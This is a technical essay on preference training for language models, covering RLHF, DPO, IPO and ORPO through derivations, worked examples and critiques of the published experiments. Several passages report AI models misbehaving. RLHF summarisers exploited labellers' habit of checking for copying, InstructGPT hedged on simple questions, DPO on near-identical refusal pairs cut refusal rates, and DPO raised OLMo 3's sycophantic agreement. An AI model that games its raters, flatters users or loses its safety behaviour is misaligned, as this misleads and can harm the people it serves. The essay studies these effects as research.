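The RLHF models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers also slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers had been checking for copying because it was quick. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the RLHF model's were accurate, against 8 of the SFT model's. Still, the 97% win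 rate measured only the labellers' idea of a good summary, which differed from the researchers'.

Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labellers and collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the ones Reddit users had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters got the top overall rating of 7 out of 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for an SFT model of the same size.

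Some of this advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. RLHF improved the ratings for every separate quality, but most of all for coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary included. All the models already scored highly for coherence, the quality that depends most on the reader's impression, so this experiment provides rather little evidence about whether comparisons improve how a text reads.

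The two methods also used data from different people. The SFT models imitated summaries by Reddit users of varying skill, whereas the reward model learned from paid labellers who received instructions and feedback and worked for thousands of hours. In a fair test, labellers would have spent the same amount of time writing good demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but say it would have been prohibitively expensive.

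### Following instructions

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked responses. The SFT baseline therefore had better data than the one in the summarisation study. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and more than half asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the responses usually had no single correct form.

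Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the largest SFT model, with 175 billion parameters, 73% of the time. A separate group of labellers who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't just been fitted to the tastes of those who had. SFT alone had already produced responses that ranked clearly above those of the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt.

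The 73% is evidence for adding RLHF after SFT, but it doesn't show that comparisons are better than demonstrations, since InstructGPT had all of the SFT model's training as well as the comparisons. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, and training the RLHF model took 60. The figure also doesn't isolate the subjective part of the job, because labellers gave one overall verdict, which could depend on tone, on whether the response kept to a requested length, or on whether it contained made-up information.

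InstructGPT also tended to hedge, sometimes telling users that a simple question had no single answer. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it went through several theories before concluding that there was no hard scientific evidence for any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their instructions to labellers to reward epistemic humility. The reward model learned this preference, and reinforcement learning then applied it to questions that didn't call for it.

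## Direct preference optimisation (DPO)

In RLHF, a developer trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. For any given reward, a formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. They rearranged this formula so that the policy's own probabilities define a reward, and trained the policy with the loss that RLHF uses for the reward model. DPO is nearly as simple to run as SFT. The software works through a fixed dataset, computes a loss for each pair of responses and updates the weights, without sampling new responses during training.

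### Deriving the loss

The RLHF objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a prompt x, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response starts from its probability under the reference model, and a higher reward multiplies that probability by a larger factor. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

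Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The least likely response has become the most likely, but the other two are still fairly common. With β = 10, the probabilities would be 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to the reference model's, and with β = 0.1, the third response would have a probability of almost 1.

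No other policy does better than π*, because the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π and π* are identical and negative otherwise.

The formula is older than DPO. On its own it is little help with text, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got rid of Z(x) by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

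r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example, the logarithms of the three probability ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and log Z(x) is 1.03. Adding log Z(x) to each logarithm recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels, and the probability that someone prefers y⁺ to y⁻ becomes

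σ(β log[π*(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π*(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

This works for the same reason that comparisons can't fix the zero point of a reward model. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π* and take the negative logarithm:

L_DPO(x, y⁺, y⁻) = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

This is the reward model's loss with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They also proved that if the reference model gives every response some probability, this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt.

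*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that the implicit reward is undefined for a response that the reference model would never write and unreliable for one that it would hardly ever write. A model that almost always writes formally is probably a poor reference for learning from chatty replies, which is a reason to run SFT first. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model that had written the responses as the reference where they could, and otherwise used a model they had fine-tuned on the chosen responses.

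### One pair, step by step

For each pair, DPO needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's gives one log-ratio per response. Training therefore involves two networks, whereas PPO may need four.

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model. Both log-ratios are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.

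The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

Gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response, as an SFT step would, and lowers that of the rejected response. According to *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026), many studies have described DPO in this way, as a weighted SFT loss combined with a negative signal.

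The weight σ(−margin) is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 3 has a weight of 0.95, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen summaries and lowered that of rejected ones without this weight, the model produced repetitive text. It answered a post about a girlfriend with "girl when when when", repeating "when" to the end. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a loss with a constant gradient on the rejected log-probability can keep pushing it down indefinitely.

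"Wrong" here means relative to the reference model. If the reference model's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, the training in the example reduces that gap by 5, to 3. The margin is positive and the loss has fallen, but the policy is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

As in RLHF, the smaller β is, the further the policy has to move from the reference model to express a given preference. Recommended values vary widely. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 and suggests starting at about 1, but used 0.1 in its Good Vibes Corp example.

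### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with at most 6 billion parameters. The models are weak by today's standards, and the results are now mostly of historical interest. However, the researchers also trained a model by SFT on the chosen responses alone, a comparison that OpenAI's example lacks. They called this baseline Preferred-FT.

In the first task, a version of GPT-2 had to continue a film review positively from its first few tokens. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave six pairs per opening. Because the classifier defined success, the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO even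 when PPO received the classifier's own scores instead of a reward model's. This is good evidence that DPO optimised its objective well on a small problem, but it is weak evidence about subjective quality, because the classifier determined what counted as positive.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same SFT model, based on GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those written by Reddit users. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% at best. PPO also got much worse at higher sampling temperatures. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

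Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model it started from. This is the paper's most direct evidence that keeping the rejected responses helps. It is also a hard test for SFT, because the chosen summaries were mostly the better of two samples from similar models, and copying them could hardly improve the model much. Summaries by good writers might have given a different result.

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of volunteers by having both compare each model's summaries with PPO's best ones. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 54% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts overstated how far the plain SFT model was behind: people preferred its summaries 43% of the time, but GPT-4 only 32%. When the prompt didn't mention conciseness, GPT-4 also tended to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

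The third task used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues and the Pythia-2.8B model. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses, producing Preferred-FT, and then trained that model with DPO. GPT-4 compared the replies with the chosen responses in the test data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses, and it did about as well as generating 128 replies with Preferred-FT and picking the best with a reward model. As with InstructGPT, the result supports adding preference training to SFT rather than replacing one with the other. The researchers had no working PPO model for comparison, because the public one they tried did no better than the untuned Pythia.

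One of the printed examples suggests caution about these wins. A user asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. In the dataset's chosen response, the assistant asked what the main points would be. The DPO model wrote a long paragraph that said the civil rights movement had helped give rise to the civil rights movement, offered to write the essay, listed some possible topics and reached the length limit mid-sentence. GPT-4 judged the DPO model's response more helpful, citing its detail and suggestions.

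### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked example these were +2 and −3. If they were −5 and −10 instead, the implicit rewards would be −0.5 and −1, and the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474. But the chosen response would be about 148 times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely.

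Several research groups had seen the probability of chosen responses fall during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and investigated which other responses gain the lost probability. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

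A fall by a factor of 148 in a reply's probability may do little harm. Over a 500-token reply, it makes each token about 1% less likely on average, and customers won't notice if the probability goes to other warm replies about the late parcel.

Razin and colleagues produced the catastrophic kind with very simple training. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", became less likely to answer "Sure" and more likely to answer "No", "Never" or "Maybe". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further,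 from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

Their explanation is based on how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and has another vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of the two. A DPO step on a pair of one-token responses moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels.

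A made-up example illustrates this, with each token represented by two numbers, the first for negation and the second for emphasis. "No" is at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −0.5). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), so negation cancels and the step only reduces emphasis. A step of size 2 leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. Starting probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes" become about 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but only "Yes" has gained probability.

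For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that measures how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two responses in a pair. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups where the two responses were more similar, and rose in the groups where they were least similar. The number of characters or words the two responses shared did not predict the effect.

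They then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model preferred refusals to compliance. The models were already fairly cautious, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. In those cases, a small reward model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

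Razin and colleagues didn't test tone. But a developer who refines a tone that a model already has will collect many pairs of warm replies in which one is only slightly warmer, and these resemble pairs of refusals in which one is only slightly better. The friendly and curt replies in OpenAI's example differ much more. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

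### Unanimous labels and the IPO loss

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection, about how far DPO pushes the two responses apart. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite gap between their rewards. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. A larger β only makes the policy reach any given margin sooner.

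Unanimous preferences are rare, but most datasets have one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. RLHF uses the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that its reward model usually underfits them and gives finite scores, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, although developers can still stop training early.

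Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a target. Write h for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the part of β. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5. In the worked example, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, h is exactly 5, so the IPO loss is zero and training on that pair stops. The DPO loss is 0.474 and would go on pushing. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the difference to the squared term, which penalises a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small.

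If many people compare the same two replies, both losses have an optimal gap that depends on how many prefer A:

| Share who prefer A | Best gap h for DPO (β = 0.1) | Best gap h for IPO (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

A larger β would shrink the first three DPO figures, but the last is infinite for any β. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, a policy at IPO's gap of 5 still writes B about once in 150 replies.

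Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems and left tests on language models to later work. In one problem, a policy chose among three actions, with one comparison for each pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on A at every setting of τ. With IPO, a large τ kept the policy close to the reference policy.

IPO also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 also differ by 5, so they too give an IPO loss of zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out more generally that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far either moves from the reference model. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-word experiments with IPO and saw similar falls.

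### Adding an SFT term or dropping pairs

A developer can make a fall in the chosen response costly by adding an SFT loss on it:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y⁺|x)

The weight α determines how much the SFT term counts. The chosen response's log-ratio is +2 in one version of the worked example and −5 in the other, so the loss is now 7α higher in the second. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a method from the same year as DPO, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC-HF), which also uses an SFT term, alongside a penalty that falls to zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set amount.

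In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. They kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most by their similarity score. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. DPO also worked as intended on a separate set of human-labelled responses from various models. These results suggest that much of the problem lay in the pairs, though discarding 95% of a dataset is expensive if people had to label it.

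*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a theoretical problem that adding an SFT term to DPO doesn't solve. In this problem, a good policy exists that never makes any response more than twice as likely as the reference model does. When β is small, DPO with an SFT term stays worse than that policy by a fixed amount, however large α is. This proves that adding an SFT term isn't guaranteed to work in general, but it doesn't show how often this failure occurs with real data.

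### DPO in late 2026

DPO is still a standard part of open-source training software. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes its implementation in TRL, a widely used library for fine-tuning language models. According to the *TRL documentation*, the original DPO loss has been the default, and IPO has been available as an option.

Commercial access to DPO is more mixed. Microsoft added DPO for the GPT-4.1 family in June 2025, according to its blog post *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025), and has published instructions for running it through its Foundry software. OpenAI offers DPO only for text conversations with a single reply to train on. It recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs for real applications, compared with the 400 in its example.

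OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 7 May 2026 the company stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's DPO documentation, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all fine-tuned versions of them shut down on 14 January 2027, so a model from one of the last permitted jobs would be usable for about a week.

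Developers who train their own models usually run DPO as a middle stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes the usual sequence as pretraining, SFT, preference tuning with RLHF or a less compute-intensive method such as DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models, follow this sequence and use DPO for preference tuning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers went straight from SFT to reinforcement learning because a program could check the answer to every training prompt. Their choice fits the vendors' advice to keep preference training for work that no program can check.

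DPO changed how OLMo 3 treats its users, although its developers did not use it mainly to set a tone. The training data included 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 sycophantically agreed with users after each training stage. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

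## Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to replace the usual SFT followed by DPO with a single training run on a pretrained model. Each step trains the model on the chosen response, as in SFT, and adds a small penalty that grows with the relative likelihood of the rejected one. They designed it this way because, in the pilot study, SFT on chosen responses had also made the rejected ones more likely.

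### The loss

ORPO compares responses by their average log-probability per token. For a response y of n tokens, P is the exponential of that average:

P(y|x) = exp{(1/n) × [log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]}

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A two-token response whose tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a P of √0.16, or 0.4. The odds of a response are

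odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

so a P of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a P of 0.8 gives odds of 4. Write P⁺ for the chosen response, P⁻ for the rejected one and OR for the odds of the chosen response divided by the odds of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

L_ORPO(x, y⁺, y⁻) = −log P⁺ + λ × [−log σ(log OR)]

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, divided by the number of tokens in that response. The second is the penalty, weighted by the setting λ (lambda). Since σ(log OR) equals OR/(1 + OR), the penalty is ln 2, or 0.693, when the two responses have equal odds, and it approaches zero as the chosen response's odds increase relative to the rejected response's.

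Suppose P is 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one. Their odds are 0.667 and 0.429, so the odds ratio is 1.556 and the penalty is 0.496. The SFT loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.916 + 0.050 = 0.966, and the weighted penalty makes up only about 5% of it.

ORPO calculates a response's odds from P, which is an average per token, not the probability of the whole response. Hong and colleagues' explanation, that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to write the response than not to write it, is therefore incorrect. A 100-token response with a P of 0.4 has odds of 0.67, but the model's probability of writing exactly that response is 0.4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁰. Without the averaging, there would be no reason to use odds, because the odds of something that unlikely are almost equal to its probability. Averaging also prevents a long reply from scoring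 lower than a short one just because it contains more tokens.

### One training run and one model

Unlike DPO, ORPO compares the two responses directly under the current policy, so it needs no reference model. Its SFT term partly fills the reference model's role, because the SFT loss rises when the chosen response becomes less likely. If P fell tenfold for both responses in the example, to 0.04 and 0.03, the penalty would rise only from 0.496 to 0.555, but the SFT loss would rise from 0.916 to 3.219. No term directly penalises distance from the starting model. That makes sense for a pretrained model, which has to change a lot before it answers like an assistant. The SFT term also teaches the model how an assistant replies, which is why Hong and colleagues could skip the separate SFT stage.

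ORPO has no reference model, so training keeps one network in memory instead of two. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, this saves 14 GB. ORPO also needs only two passes through a network for each preference pair, one per response, while DPO needs four. Hong and colleagues timed both methods on Mistral 7B, using two A100 GPUs and one pass through UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. ORPO took 5.5 hours and DPO took 12.6, not including the SFT stage that DPO needs first. Each GPU could process four pairs at a time with ORPO but only one with DPO.

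Developers can reduce this advantage. The reference model and the dataset don't change during DPO, so the software can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model. Many developers also train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. They can then switch the adapter off to recover the reference model, without loading a second copy.

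### The gradient

The gradient of the penalty takes two steps to derive. The log-odds of a response are log P − log(1 − P), and their derivative with respect to log P is 1 + P/(1 − P), which simplifies to 1/(1 − P). The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and with z = log OR this is −1/(1 + OR). Multiplying the two gives

∇L_OR = −[1/(1 + OR)] × [∇ log P⁺/(1 − P⁺) − ∇ log P⁻/(1 − P⁻)]

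where L_OR is the penalty before weighting by λ. As in DPO, the first factor is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves.

In the worked example, the first factor is 0.391. The factor 1/(1 − P) is 1.667 for the chosen response and 1.429 for the rejected one, so the penalty raises log P⁺ with a weight of 0.652 and lowers log P⁻ with a weight of 0.559. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces these weights to 0.065 and 0.056, and the SFT term adds a weight of 1 on the chosen response. ORPO therefore raises log P⁺ with a total weight of 1.065, about 19 times the weight with which it lowers log P⁻.

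Hong and colleagues' gradient equation lacks the minus sign because their derivation starts from log σ instead of −log σ. A developer who used the printed formula for gradient descent would make the rejected response more likely. The error shouldn't have affected their experiments, because they state the loss correctly and training software computes gradients from the loss. They also wrongly wrote in their March 2024 preprint that the factor 1/(1 − P) amplifies the gradient when P is low. The factor rises with P, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 10 at P = 0.9. In the version published that November, they corrected "low" to "high" but did not add the minus sign.

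The correction shows that ORPO pushes down a rejected response less as that response becomes less likely. If P⁻ in the example fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the weight on the rejected response would fall from 0.559 to 0.077, before multiplying by λ. This guards against the kind of runaway suppression that produced "girl when when when" in the DPO experiments.

### Why odds and not probabilities

A simpler penalty would use the ratio P⁺/P⁻ instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected responses too much, because the probabilities would have to move further apart before the penalty became small.

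A penalty of 0.127 requires a log-ratio of 2. If P⁺ is 0.4, the log-probability ratio reaches 2 when P⁻ falls to 0.054, and the log-odds ratio reaches it at 0.083. If P⁺ is 0.8, the figures are 0.108 and 0.351, a much bigger difference. With a β of 0.2 multiplying the log-probability ratio, as in DPO-style methods, P⁻ in the first case would have to fall to about 0.00002 to reach the same penalty. The odds ratio is milder only in where training ends up. At the starting point of the worked example, it pushes the rejected response down harder, with a weight of 0.559 against 0.429 for the probability ratio.

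Hong and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback with the probability ratio and the odds ratio, keeping all other settings identical. The average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4 (a probability below 0.02) with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The researchers worry that such suppression would damage a model that is still learning to hold a conversation, since good and bad replies share most of their tokens.

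The choice probably matters less in ordinary training than the argument suggests. In most of the runs that Hong and colleagues plot, the average log-probabilities lie between about −2.5 and −0.9, so P is between 0.08 and 0.41, and at such values odds are not very different from probabilities. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RAINBOW PO*, made the connection exact. They proved that when the chosen response is ahead, the ORPO penalty is at most

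−log σ[(log P⁺ − log P⁻) / (1 − P⁻)]

and very close to it when the gap is small. In the worked example, this formula gives 0.509 and the true penalty is 0.496. The formula is a DPO loss with no reference model, with log-probabilities averaged over tokens, and with 1/(1 − P⁻) in the place of β. In the range of P above, that factor lies between about 1.1 and 1.7. ORPO can therefore be understood as SFT plus a lightly weighted relative of DPO.

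### The weight of the penalty

Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. They also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and tracked both responses:

- With λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely, and the rejected ones stayed close to them and didn't fall.
- With λ = 0.5, the chosen responses rose and the rejected ones fell.
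- With λ = 1.0, both fell, the rejected ones further.

The last result shows that the SFT term doesn't always prevent likelihood displacement. But displacement isn't inevitable at λ = 1.0. When the same researchers trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF with that setting, the likelihood of the chosen responses rose about as much as under SFT, while the likelihood of the rejected ones fell.

Hong and colleagues then compared the Mistral models with λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores by category. The stronger penalty (λ = 1.0) led to lower scores in maths, reasoning and information extraction, where questions usually have a definite answer, but higher scores in roleplay, humanities and science, where they describe the questions as lacking hard answers.

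This is close to a direct test of the vendors' advice, because only the weight of the comparison changed while the model, data and method stayed the same. The result supports the advice, but only weakly, because MT-Bench has just ten questions per category, the researchers report one model for each setting, and they don't list writing, arguably the category closest to tone, among those that improved. They also suggest that the larger margin made the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses, which isn't quite the same as learning taste from comparisons.

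### The 2024 results

Hong and colleagues' main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, won 48.4% of comparisons after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rates were 0.1%, 0.8% and 6.4%.

However, the methods received different amounts of training. The SFT model was trained on the data for one pass, and DPO then had up to three passes. ORPO had up to ten, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. ORPO includes SFT on the chosen responses, so part of its lead over the SFT model could be the result of more SFT. An SFT baseline with the same number of passes would have shown whether it was.

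The Llama-2 comparison is weaker still. After ORPO, the 7-billion-parameter model won 81.3% of comparisons, compared with 71.3% for Meta's own chat version, which was trained with RLHF. The researchers' SFT and DPO versions of Llama-2 produced outputs that "could not be evaluated". Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that ORPO can learn from limited data where SFT and DPO failed. But when a baseline produces unusable text, something usually went wrong in its training, and the failed baseline can't show how much better ORPO is than a working one.

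For Mistral 7B, the ORPO paper compares ORPO with Zephyr-β, a public model that other researchers trained from the same base model, using SFT on 200,000 conversations and then DPO on UltraFeedback. The better ORPO model, trained for one pass on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, won 12.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while Zephyr-β won 11.0%. With standard errors of about 1 point each, this is a tie, as are their MT-Bench scores of 7.32 and 7.33. That is still a good result for ORPO, because it used far less data.

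The most controlled comparison used OPT, a family of small and now very old models from Meta. Each figure is the share of comparisons that ORPO won:

| Dataset and model size | Against SFT | Against SFT, then DPO | Against SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
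| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

ORPO beat SFT at all three model sizes, but it clearly beat DPO only at the largest. Hong and colleagues describe the advantage over DPO as growing with size, but three sizes, all tiny by current standards, are weak evidence of a trend. The judge was a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset as the models it judged. It could measure how well each model had learned that dataset's preferences, but a small reward model can't establish what people would think of the replies. The models also had the same unequal numbers of training passes as in the Phi-2 comparison.

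### Diversity

Hong and colleagues also measured how varied the replies were. They sampled five replies to each of 160 prompts, converted each reply into a vector that represents its content, and calculated the average similarity between replies. Phi-2's replies to the same prompt were more similar after ORPO (0.89) than after DPO (0.80), but its replies to different prompts were less similar after ORPO (0.52) than after DPO (0.60). Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO makes replies more specific to the instruction.

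Llama-2 showed the same pattern with smaller differences for the same prompt (0.90 and 0.89), but its DPO version is apparently the one whose outputs nobody could evaluate, so I put little weight on that comparison.

The lower variety per prompt is to be expected, since most of ORPO's loss is SFT on a single target. ORPO therefore has much the same weakness as SFT with one demonstration per prompt.

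### Giving ORPO its own SFT stage

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether combining the two stages is a good idea. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training so that no method had extra data, and tuned the settings of each method separately. One-stage ORPO could have two passes through the data, to match one pass of SFT and one of preference training. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's liking for long answers:

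| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |
| SFT, then the ORPO penalty alone | 24.1% |

One-stage ORPO beat SFT but performed far worse than DPO. Adding an SFT stage didn't help as long as the SFT term stayed in the loss. When the researchers trained on the odds-ratio penalty alone, ORPO matched DPO. Evidently, ORPO's contrast between responses was as useful as DPO's but became less effective when combined with SFT in one loss.

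Gorbatovski and colleagues had suspected that the SFT term was redundant, because the penalty can be written as

−log P⁺ − log(1 − P⁻) + log[P⁺(1 − P⁻) + P⁻(1 − P⁺)]

and its first part is already the SFT loss. The third part offsets much of the first, though, which is why the penalty hardly changed when both probabilities fell tenfold in the earlier example. A model that has finished SFT can probably afford to lose that anchor, whereas a pretrained model can't.

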